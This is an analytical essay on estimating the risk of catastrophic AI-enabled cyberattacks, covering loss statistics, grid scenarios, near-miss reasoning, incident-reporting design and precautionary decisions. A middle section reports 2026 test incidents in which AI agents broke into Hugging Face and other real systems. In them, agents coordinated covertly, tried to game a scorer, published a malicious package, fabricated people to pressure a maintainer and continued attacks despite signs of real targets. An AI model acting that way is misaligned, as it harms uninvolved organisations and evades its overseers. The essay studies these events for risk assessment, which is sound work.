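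The early figures are less reliable. For the worms SoBig and MyDoom, he relied on the security firm mi2g, which did not explain its method and which critics accused of spreading fear. He argues that if biased sources exaggerated the losses, the true losses were even smaller, which would strengthen his case that they are manageable. That is right about the total, but exaggerated early figures would weaken his other argument, that losses have fallen sharply since 2004, because part of the fall would come from the exaggeration.

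### What 24 events cannot rule out

None of these events reached the $100 billion in the working threshold for a catastrophe. But the largest loss so far is a poor guide to the largest possible one when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events are vastly larger than the rest. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) treats cyber losses as heavy-tailed, and Johansmeyer's list has this shape. The median event on it cost about $5 billion, and the two largest account for 41 per cent of the total.

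We can describe such a tail simply with a power law, in which every tenfold rise in the loss makes events rarer by the same factor. If we fit one to all 24 events, losses ten times as large are about a third as common, and about 9 per cent of such events should exceed $100 billion. If we use only the seven events since 2009, losses ten times as large are about a tenth as common, and only 0.7 per cent should exceed $100 billion. Given how often events occurred in each period, these fits imply that the chance of a $100 billion event is about 8 per cent a year using the whole list, but only 0.3 per cent a year using the events since 2009.

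Neither number is very reliable. The curve for the whole list predicts about two events above $100 billion, and there were none, so 8 per cent is probably too high. The recent curve is based on only seven events. At 95 per cent confidence, those seven are compatible with anything from less than 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 7 of such events passing $100 billion. The 2022 study also found that the frequency and severity of losses change substantially over time, so both periods may be poor guides to 2027.

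Past losses are evidence against the claim that a $100 billion attack was already likely in an ordinary year before frontier models, but they don't limit how large future losses could be. Johansmeyer accepts that the worst could be yet to come, though he thinks it much less likely than people fear. In War on the Rocks, he expects potential losses to grow as more of the economy comes to depend on computers.

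How quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger also affects how a government should spend its money. If $10 billion attacks are ten times as common as $100 billion ones, as the recent events suggest, the two sizes contribute equally to the expected loss. If they are only three times as common, as the whole list suggests, the larger attacks contribute more than three times as much. Measures that work only in extreme cases are then easier to justify.

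### A week without power for 100 million people

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that a cyberattack on the grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused. If we measure disruption in people multiplied by days, the worst attack so far was equivalent to about 280,000 people losing power for six hours. The report's summary gives no probability for a $100 billion attack.

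GovAI's figures imply a cost of about $143 per person per day. According to Fortune (2015), a 2015 study by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge estimated that a blackout of about four days in the north-eastern United States, caused by attackers taking 50 generators offline, would cost $243 billion. Even if that blackout also hit 100 million people, the daily cost per person would be more than four times GovAI's.

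Some of the gap may come from what each study counts. The Lloyd's figure includes indirect losses, which can be much larger than the immediate ones. *Cyber-Attack on UK Power Sites Could Cost £442bn* (Moore, 2016) reports a study of a hypothetical attack on Britain's power grid and water system, with an immediate impact of up to £85 billion and a cost of up to £442 billion over five years. In a later Lloyd's scenario, an attack on the global financial system causes $3.5 trillion in losses, also over five years. Johansmeyer doubts that anyone can extrapolate to such extremes from so little data. His objection is fair, but the lack of data also weakens confident claims that such losses can't happen.

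GovAI's assumption that the blackout would last a week may be too pessimistic. In London Business News' *Could Britain be plunged into darkness?*, Zoë Yujnovich, the chief executive of Britain's National Grid, says that three days should be enough to repair the damage from even an extreme attack on its system. If American operators could restore power that quickly, the same blackout would cost about $43 billion at GovAI's daily rate. It would still cross the working threshold, because millions of people would have lost an essential service for days. But Yujnovich has reason to sound reassuring about her own company, and nobody has tested her estimate in a real attack. Great Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power. The UK Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* assessment treats one as its reasonable worst case and calls the likelihood low.

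### What AI makes easier, and what it doesn't

AI helps most with the work of preparing such an attack, including studying specialised equipment. Attackers also have time to use what they learn, because some weaknesses last for years and, as Sabin reports, utilities can't simply switch off their systems to repair them.

But getting into one utility, or even ten, wouldn't cause the blackout GovAI describes. In the two scenarios GovAI considers, attackers either physically damage critical equipment or trigger a cascade of failures and then keep the power off. It finds no single technical obstacle that AI could remove. Attackers mainly lack the organisation to combine many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. They would also have to keep up the attack while thousands of engineers tried to restore power.

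Swarms of AI agents may eventually help attackers coordinate the many tasks involved in attacking a power grid. They could probably take over much of the planning and the work on computers. Testing a plan against equipment they can't reach, or predicting how a damaged grid and its operators will react, would be harder. An attacker who gets those things wrong may cause an outage that lasts an afternoon instead of a week. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) finds that blackouts caused by cyberattacks have so far been milder and easier to remedy than people feared, and considers one affecting tens of millions of people highly improbable.

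AI doesn't remove the fear of retaliation either. The strongest states may already be able to carry out the attack GovAI describes, so making it easier for them might change little outside a war. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, says the United States would respond to an attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. A careful attacker might therefore choose a less damaging attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes an attacker who wants to do billions of dollars of damage without making retaliation certain, and a scenario in which about a million customers lose power.

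Nakasone also suggests that a state that has already hacked the systems that supply food or water could cause an outage by accident if it lost control of an AI agent. Several former officials told Axios that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. An accident would probably end sooner than a planned campaign because the state responsible would want to stop it. But that state might be slow to admit what had happened, or unable to regain control of the agent.

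GovAI concludes that the ability to carry out a $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly measures aimed only at such attacks. AI would probably pose worse dangers in other fields before it let unskilled people carry one out. Attacks that cause about $10 billion in damage look much easier, and GovAI thinks the ability to carry out one of those may be a more useful trigger. That seems right, because a government waiting for evidence that AI enables $100 billion attacks might fail to act once it enables $10 billion ones.

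### Bridgewater's one in three

On 13 November 2026, the investment firm Bridgewater published *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*. In it, Attar and Habib (2026) write that the firm is managing money on the assumption of "a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". They give no minimum loss, number of victims or length of outage for such an attack, and they leave its potential impacts to a later piece.

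Bridgewater is clearer about how it tracks attacks. It collected public disclosures, press reports and company filings, and adjusted them for reporting delays. Attar and Habib find that zero-day exploits have roughly doubled since the release of the first open-weight models capable of serious cyber attacks. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days. If that is right, a worm that exploits unpatched machines, as NotPetya did, would find more of them. But these figures measure how often and how fast attackers strike. Getting from them to a one-in-three chance of destabilising an economy takes a separate judgement, which the firm doesn't explain alongside the number.

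Whether Bridgewater's estimate of one in three is plausible depends on what "destabilizing" means. On Johansmeyer's list, 7 of the 27 years from 1998 to 2024, about one in four, had at least one event that cost $10 billion or more in 2025 dollars. Only one of those years came after 2008. So if Bridgewater means a $10 billion attack, its estimate is close to the long-run rate and several times the recent one. If it means a $100 billion attack, its estimate is at least four times the one from the pessimistic curve and about a hundred times the one from the recent curve. Bridgewater presumably means something closer to $100 billion, since NotPetya didn't destabilize the world economy. AI could have raised the risk that much, but a doubling of zero-days is nowhere near enough to show it.

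People disagree just as widely about what "catastrophic" means. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one participant who says that attacks involving AI already far exceed a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year. That may be true of thousands of attacks combined, even if no single attack came close to $20 billion.

A fund also has different reasons from a forecaster for choosing a number. Bridgewater could sensibly plan for a higher chance than it believes if being caught unprepared would cost it far more than buying unneeded protection. It may also profit if other investors come to share its fears. But an investor who is badly wrong loses money, a risk that most people who sign warnings don't take.

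The forecast gives a one-in-three chance but doesn't say how large a loss would count or whether accidents would, so it could be hard to tell in November 2027 whether it has come true. Attar and Habib wrote the day after a series of outages at Microsoft, and they urge investors to take such events seriously even before anyone knows whether attackers were involved. That is sensible advice for someone protecting a portfolio, but it doesn't settle which events count toward the forecast. US officials later said they had found no evidence that the broader run of outages that month was malicious, according to Skinner.

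## What near misses can and cannot show

No cyberattack has yet done $100 billion of damage, so nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting past cases. Airlines have a similar problem with their worst accidents. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations learn when "history is not generous with experience". One strategy is to study the few real events in much more detail, and another is to learn from events that nearly happened.

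Near misses are useful mainly because there are more of them than disasters. If one dangerous event in a hundred ends in disaster, counting dangerous events gives a hundred times as much data as counting disasters. But forecasting disasters from near misses requires knowing what fraction of dangerous events end in disaster. Aviation investigators can estimate that fraction because they have seen both near-collisions and crashes, but nobody can yet estimate it for a cyber catastrophe.

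A near miss is also ambiguous. March and colleagues observed that when a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, an airline can conclude either that its flights are dangerous or that its pilots are good at avoiding collisions.

### Mistaking luck for safety

People tend to draw the comfortable conclusion from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

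In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do next. They showed two groups the same failure data, but gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Its members felt safer, although the risk they could have calculated from the data was the same for both groups.

A little extra confidence after a near miss can be reasonable when people don't know the risk. Suppose a storm has either a 10 or a 40 per cent chance of wrecking a vehicle, and both figures seem equally likely. If the vehicle survives one storm, the probability that the lower figure is right rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and the chance of losing the vehicle in the next storm falls from 25 to 22 per cent. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether such updating explained their results, but concluded that people felt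 the risk was lower without having learned much from the near misses.

Expertise may not protect people from this mistake. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who read about near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true both of the general public and of people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters.

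The effect can also reverse. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur read it as a sign of resilience and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened read it as a sign of vulnerability and took more. The pattern held for decisions about a house in a hurricane's path, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig. The decisions were hypothetical, so the experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its strength among company managers.

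Whether a near miss is evidence of safety or of danger depends on whether whatever prevented the harm would prevent it again. If a burglar gives up because the door is locked, the owner has learned that the lock works, but if he gives up because a dog happens to bark next door, the owner has learned only that someone is trying to get in.

### What happened in 2026

In July, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing both models on ExploitGym, a set of hard hacking problems. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 unauthorised messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026),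 the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems.

The consequences for other people were small. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Many organisations download those files, so tampering could have spread the harm far beyond one company.

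Hugging Face's staff, with help from AI, detected and stopped the intrusion, which is some evidence of resilience. The agents' narrow aim also limited the harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". No defence was responsible for that narrow aim, and the next intruder may have a different one.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the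 registry's security systems removed it. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

AISI discovered the incident on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" because it depended on people being alert.

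Those 19 actions amount to far fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence. Most came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. AISI's counts imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. This suggests that the models differ, but the connections between runs make it hard to say by how much.

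### What the incidents show about capability

The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest evidence of capability of the three. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) concluded that abilities measured in tests apply in real-world settings, including against systems whose source code the models can't see. That is a fair conclusion about what is possible. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Hugging Face had staff defending it, and the agents still got a long way before anyone stopped them.

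The attack on Hugging Face is poor evidence of how often such attacks would succeed. The agents targeted the company because they had inferred that it held something useful for their test, and nobody knows how many comparable companies would have kept them out. The attack also involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more computing effort than its customers can use.

Anthropic's cases are mainly evidence that some real organisations are easy to break into and don't notice when it happens. They show less about what the models can do, because weak passwords and other basic failings were enough to let the models in. The six runs in 141,006 shouldn't be read as a success rate, because in most of the other runs the models presumably never tried to attack a real system.

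### What they show about the models' conduct

OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents thought the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise the agents' scores.

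Some of the agents read the messages, called the activity unethical and refused to join. Another recognised that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused, but it carried on after a second agent told it to go ahead, so its objection was a weak safeguard.

The conditions were unusual, though. OpenAI had found no model that could solve 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed with each other. In a later test, the models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. So the incident shows how some agents behave when they have an apparently impossible task, a lot of time and few safeguards.

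Anthropic made the mistake that Dillon and Tinsley describe, though it was more careful than most of their participants. In July it expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped an attack unprompted after identifying its target as real. In a later assessment, Anthropic restarted the model from different points in the same run and found that it usually continued the attack. The company now thinks the model may have stopped by luck.

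Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it blamed the break-ins mainly on a badly configured test, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. It now thinks the models were also reckless and gave too little weight to signs that their targets were real. When Anthropic edited the record to make those signs clearer, Mythos 5 kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. But the newer models always said first that they thought the environment was simulated, which it was, so they could behave better or worse on a real network.

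### What they show about developers' care

The evidence about how careful the organisations were requires the least extrapolation, because it concerns what they did. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent leaving unauthorised messages and other agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios. OpenAI had AI systems that could read its models' reasoning and flag misconduct, but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

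About a week passed before OpenAI learned what its agents had done. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Forlini.

Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, didn't know for months that some of their test machines were online. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider as the models improved. It contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had already gone on for up to three days.

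Narayanan and Kapoor claim that known methods could have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and the same holds for all three cases. People who worry about loss of control can reply that three organisations that specialise in dangerous AI abilities failed to use those methods. Both points are right. The cases don't show how careful developers will be next year, because OpenAI and Anthropic afterwards paused some of their work and added controls.

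### Why they show little about criminals

In all three cases, the organisations testing the models had turned off safeguards that ordinary customers face. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. None of the incidents shows how many criminals could get a model of similar ability without the safeguards, or profit from using it.

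Near misses could also lead us to underestimate what a criminal would do. A criminal who got as far into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did might have locked the company's files or altered what its users download.

For five days, though, the July attack would have looked like evidence of criminal use. When Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, the company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study but didn't know who was responsible. It wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" its industry had been expecting. If OpenAI hadn't found the connection, people could well have counted this accident as a deliberate attack. Some other attacks that victims attribute to hostile hackers may have similar origins, though nobody has shown that any do.

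### How far four reports should move a forecast

OpenAI and one of the outside investigators called the July incident a "warning shot". The investigator, writing a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, added that it "might be the last one we get". How much such warnings should change a forecast depends on how many of them people would have expected anyway.

As an illustration, suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent probability that the world is dangerous, meaning that AI agents are likely to cause a catastrophe within a few years. She expects three reported near misses a year if it is dangerous and one if it isn't. Then four reports arrive in a year. If reports arrive independently at an average rate of r a year, the probability of exactly four is

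r⁴ × e⁻ʳ / 24.

The probability of the four reports is about 16.8 per cent if the world is dangerous and 1.5 per cent if it isn't, so they are about 11 times as likely in the dangerous world. Her odds that the world is dangerous rise from 1:9 to about 11:9, a probability of about 55 per cent.

Now suppose better reporting has doubled both expected rates, to six and two. The same four reports then have a probability of 13.4 per cent in the dangerous world and 9.0 per cent in the other, a ratio of about 1.5, so they raise her probability from 10 per cent to only about 14 per cent.

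| Reports in the year | Probability of danger, reporting unchanged | Probability of danger, reporting doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 12% | 2% |
| 4 | 55% | 14% |
| 6 | 92% | 60% |

With the doubled rates, two reports in a year should reassure her, because she would expect that many if the world were safe. If she thinks reporting is equally likely to have doubled or stayed the same, four reports should bring her estimate to about 24 per cent. This is closer to 14 than to 55, because four reports would be much more likely in a safe world if reporting had doubled.

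The 55 per cent depends heavily on the expected rates, which are invented. If she had expected two reports a year in a dangerous world instead of three, four reports would have raised her estimate only to about 40 per cent. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 55 per cent to the real summer of 2026, even though OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta all reported that models under test had acted against real systems.

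Reporting also changed that summer. Anthropic's incidents had already happened when OpenAI made its disclosure, and they might have stayed hidden if Anthropic hadn't then searched for them. Its first search missed a fourth incident, from January, so it widened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring about Anthropic's past tests, and anyone who counts the four incidents as evidence should count this result too. However, Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic also found that one set of its AI monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An AI search for incidents could miss others in the same way.

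Incentives can distort the count of near misses in either direction. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were. But disclosure also carries legal risk. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other developers may decide it is safer not to look for incidents of their own.

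### What an incident report should record

A count of near misses is hard to interpret unless we know how many opportunities there were for one. If developers run ten times as many tests, they should expect about ten times as many near misses, even if the models behave no worse. A reporting system should therefore record how many runs each model had and how long they lasted. AISI's figures for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are useful because they include this. The count of 1,200 agents that exchanged messages at OpenAI would be more informative if we also knew how many could have done so but didn't.

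The system should also record whether each case came to light through an alert, a victim's complaint or a search of old records. Developers should report searches that found nothing, and how thorough those searches were. With that information, someone doing the calculation above could estimate how much reporting had improved instead of guessing that it had doubled.

Each report should state what stopped the harm and whether the same thing would probably stop it again. Where possible, the developer should restart the model from the same point many times, as Anthropic did. A manager who read only that "the model stopped" might take it as proof of resilience, even if the model stopped in 3 of 20 attempts. Reports should also state which safeguards were off, how much computing power the model could use, what its instructions were and whether its task was possible. Readers need these details to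 judge how much the incident has in common with ordinary use.

Records should separate harm that happened from harm that could have happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, does this in a public monitor that distinguishes AI incidents from hazards. But an event can be classified carefully and still be explained wrongly. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a summary written by an AI system, attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments, which was also Anthropic's main explanation in July.

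Outside investigators need enough access to check the developer's explanation. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the first warning signs had appeared in May. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. It also suggests starting with narrower investigations so the public gets the basic facts sooner. Anthropic has agreed to give METR records from outside the period of its incidents and has allowed employees to share confidential information with METR.

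Early reports will still contain mistakes, but waiting until every detail is certain would make them useless as warnings. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that companies should correct their accounts openly and date each change, so readers can see what they knew at the time. A reporting system should also keep the old versions. From Anthropic's latest account alone, nobody could see that the company had first taken a lucky stop as a reason for optimism.

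## What acting too early and acting too late have cost

Even with good incident reports, someone has to decide when to act, and may act too early or too late. It is fairer to judge such decisions by what people knew at the time, the expense and harm their choice caused, and what would probably have happened if they had chosen differently than by the outcome alone.

### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it released only the smallest version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. When OpenAI decided to hold the model back, it had samples of convincing text but no evidence of misuse, and in November it reported that it still had no strong evidence of misuse.

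The alarm about GPT-2 was probably false. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing, and no wave of fake news followed. The delay therefore held back the ability for about six months at most. It also did little harm, since researchers had to wait only nine months to study the full model. OpenAI had good reason to start cautiously, because it could release the model at any time but couldn't recall the files once people had downloaded them. The more lasting harm was to the company's credibility, because some researchers took the warning for a publicity stunt.

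### Nineteen days without Fable

The US licence rule of 12 June 2026 was much harsher and led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski relay reports that someone had bypassed the safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits. The Commerce Department published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos, and on 1 July foreign customers got Fable back with tighter safeguards.

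If the reports are right, there was a case for switching the models off until Anthropic repaired the safeguards. But the fault had nothing to do with customers' nationality. An American criminal could have used the same trick, and lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. The restriction probably didn't keep much from foreign attackers, since older Claude models and Chinese open-weight ones could reportedly do the same work. It also didn't cover what developers do with their own models, and a month later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

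Defenders abroad lost a tool they had been using, and some businesses had to stop in the middle of a task. Nobody has measured how many flaws went unrepaired as a result, but it may not have been many in 19 days.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect the greater harm to come from lost trust, and compare the models to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, spending tens of billions of dollars in total. France's president has already warned that European governments can't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. If allies now pay for duplicates of American AI, a measure that lasted less than three weeks could be one of the year's most expensive precautions.

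### The outages of November 2026

Some officials thought that the opposite mistake, fixing software flaws too fast, had caused a series of failures in November. Microsoft's email and meeting services went down around the world on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States, and banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had problems. Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, said the likely cause was organisations hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found (Singh, *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected the same cause at the NSA.

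The explanation doesn't fit what investigators later found in the two best-documented cases. It was plausible because Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a fix for the servers that direct its network traffic. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the company had rolled the fix out gradually from July, and that it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests had missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines. The defect appeared when Teams traffic moved onto these servers while nearly 14 per cent of their capacity was out of service. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's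 *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

The FAA's problem began when a contractor installed a router in Arkansas during a telecommunications upgrade. "We had a bad installation," the agency's head told Congress, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). The contractor blamed two types of router that didn't work together, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026). Neither account involves a security patch.

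So both outages would probably have happened even without any hurried patches in November. Hurried patches may still have caused some of the other outages, which have had less public explanation. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports warnings from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly makes downtime more likely if people aren't careful. That seems right in general, but we don't yet know how much harm hurried patching has done in 2026.

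Microsoft's outage shows how much harm one faulty change can do. Email was down for almost 24 hours, British hospitals cancelled some operations, and one consultancy put the losses at about $7 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). A slower rollout wouldn't have helped, because three months had already passed without trouble. Tests on the newest machines or barriers that kept the overload from spreading might have helped.

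### Hurrying only where it matters

CISA's June directive, which set the three-day deadline, tries to limit such risks by asking agencies to hurry less often. It lists four risk factors: attackers can reach the system from the internet, are known to be using the flaw already, can automate the attack, and can use the flaw to take control of the system. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* says agencies have three days to fix flaws with all four factors, but Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) says three factors are enough. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1 per cent of flaws needed a fix within three days, and about 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade.

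Suppose an agency has 10,000 flaws to patch. A hurried patch causes an outage one time in 500, and a properly tested patch causes one one time in 5,000 (both rates are invented). If the agency hurries every patch, it should expect 20 outages. If it hurries 1 per cent of them and tests the rest, it should expect about two.

This works only if the agency picks the right 1 per cent. Of about 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363, so most can probably wait. But one of CISA's four factors is whether attackers have already used the flaw, and that evidence comes too late to protect the first victims.

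Agencies also seem unlikely to meet the 7 December 2026 deadline for adopting the new timelines, which Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls "bordering on unrealistic". Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can patch that fast today. In 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws on that list, down from 38 per cent the year before.

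### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit for the flaw, reportedly developed by the NSA. On 12 May the WannaCry worm used that exploit to spread to more than 150 countries, locking computers in hospitals, banks and factories. By then the patch had been available for 59 days and the exploit had been public for 28.

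The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) that WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS) and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The government later put the cost at £92 million. The NHS's digital agency had told trusts in March and April to install the patch, but the health department had no formal way to check that they did. The agency had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none passed.

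It is unusually clear that trusts would have escaped most or all of the damage if they had installed the patch everywhere, because a patched computer wasn't open to this exploit. Some had reasons to wait, since scanners and other medical equipment can stop working after an update. But a trust that started testing the patch when the exploit became public would have had four weeks to finish before the attack. WannaCry is therefore a better argument for making sure that someone checks whether urgent patches have been installed at all than for installing every patch in three days.

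The delay could have led to much greater losses than the roughly $4 billion recorded worldwide. Marcus Hutchins found an address in the worm's code that worked as an off switch, and activated it on the first day.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

In the 1990s, many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Organisations worldwide spent an estimated $300 billion or more finding and correcting them. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded the danger had been imaginary.

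We should expect a quiet New Year if the danger was imaginary, but also if it was real and the repairs worked. Suppose someone thought the danger was equally likely to be real or imaginary, and believed that if it was real, repairs would prevent serious trouble 95 per cent of the time. After the quiet New Year, her probability that the danger had been real should fall only from 50 per cent to about 49 per cent.

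She could learn more by looking at people who made few repairs. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending was unnecessary, because countries and small firms that had done little also had few problems. If a real danger would have caused them visible trouble 80 per cent of the time, she should lower her estimate to about 16 per cent after their quiet New Year. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because they often used software that its makers had already corrected for everyone. They could also wait and fix minor faults as they appeared, which was reasonable for a small shop but not for a power station.

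Some unrepaired faults did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date change, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told they were at low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. One such case doesn't justify spending $300 billion, but it shows that the fault was real.

If 2027 passes without major attacks, the same doubt will remain about the August letter. Defenders can make the question easier to answer by recording what they repair. If hospitals find and remove 5,000 weaknesses that current models can exploit, the danger was real for those hospitals. It probably wasn't if testers could rarely exploit anything before the repairs. Defenders could also leave some decoy computers unpatched to compare with the repaired ones, a comparison that people in 2000 mostly lacked.

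### How many alarms are false?

*Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in 2001 by the EU's European Environment Agency, is the best-known study of late action. One of its 14 cases is asbestos. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that the dust was harming workers, but Britain didn't ban the last common type until 1999.

One objection is that the agency had chosen warnings that came true, so for a second volume, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms. They judged that only four involved regulators acting against a danger that turned out to be very small or nonexistent. The others included real risks, risks that scientists were still debating, and warnings that had never led to regulation.

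One of the four was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. After an outbreak at an army base killed a soldier, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing illness, per 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all. Officials knew that a new flu strain had spread between soldiers and that an earlier pandemic had killed millions, so preparing a vaccine was sensible. But they could have stored it and waited to see whether the disease spread beyond the base, as some scientists suggested at the time.

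This review's 4 false alarms in 88 cases, or about 5 per cent, can't be taken as the rate for warnings in general, because the cases are ones that critics complained about, not a random sample. Some of the undecided cases may also turn out to be false alarms. A false alarm can be hard to recognise once regulators have acted, because nobody sees what would have happened if they had left the product alone, and researchers may lose interest in the product.

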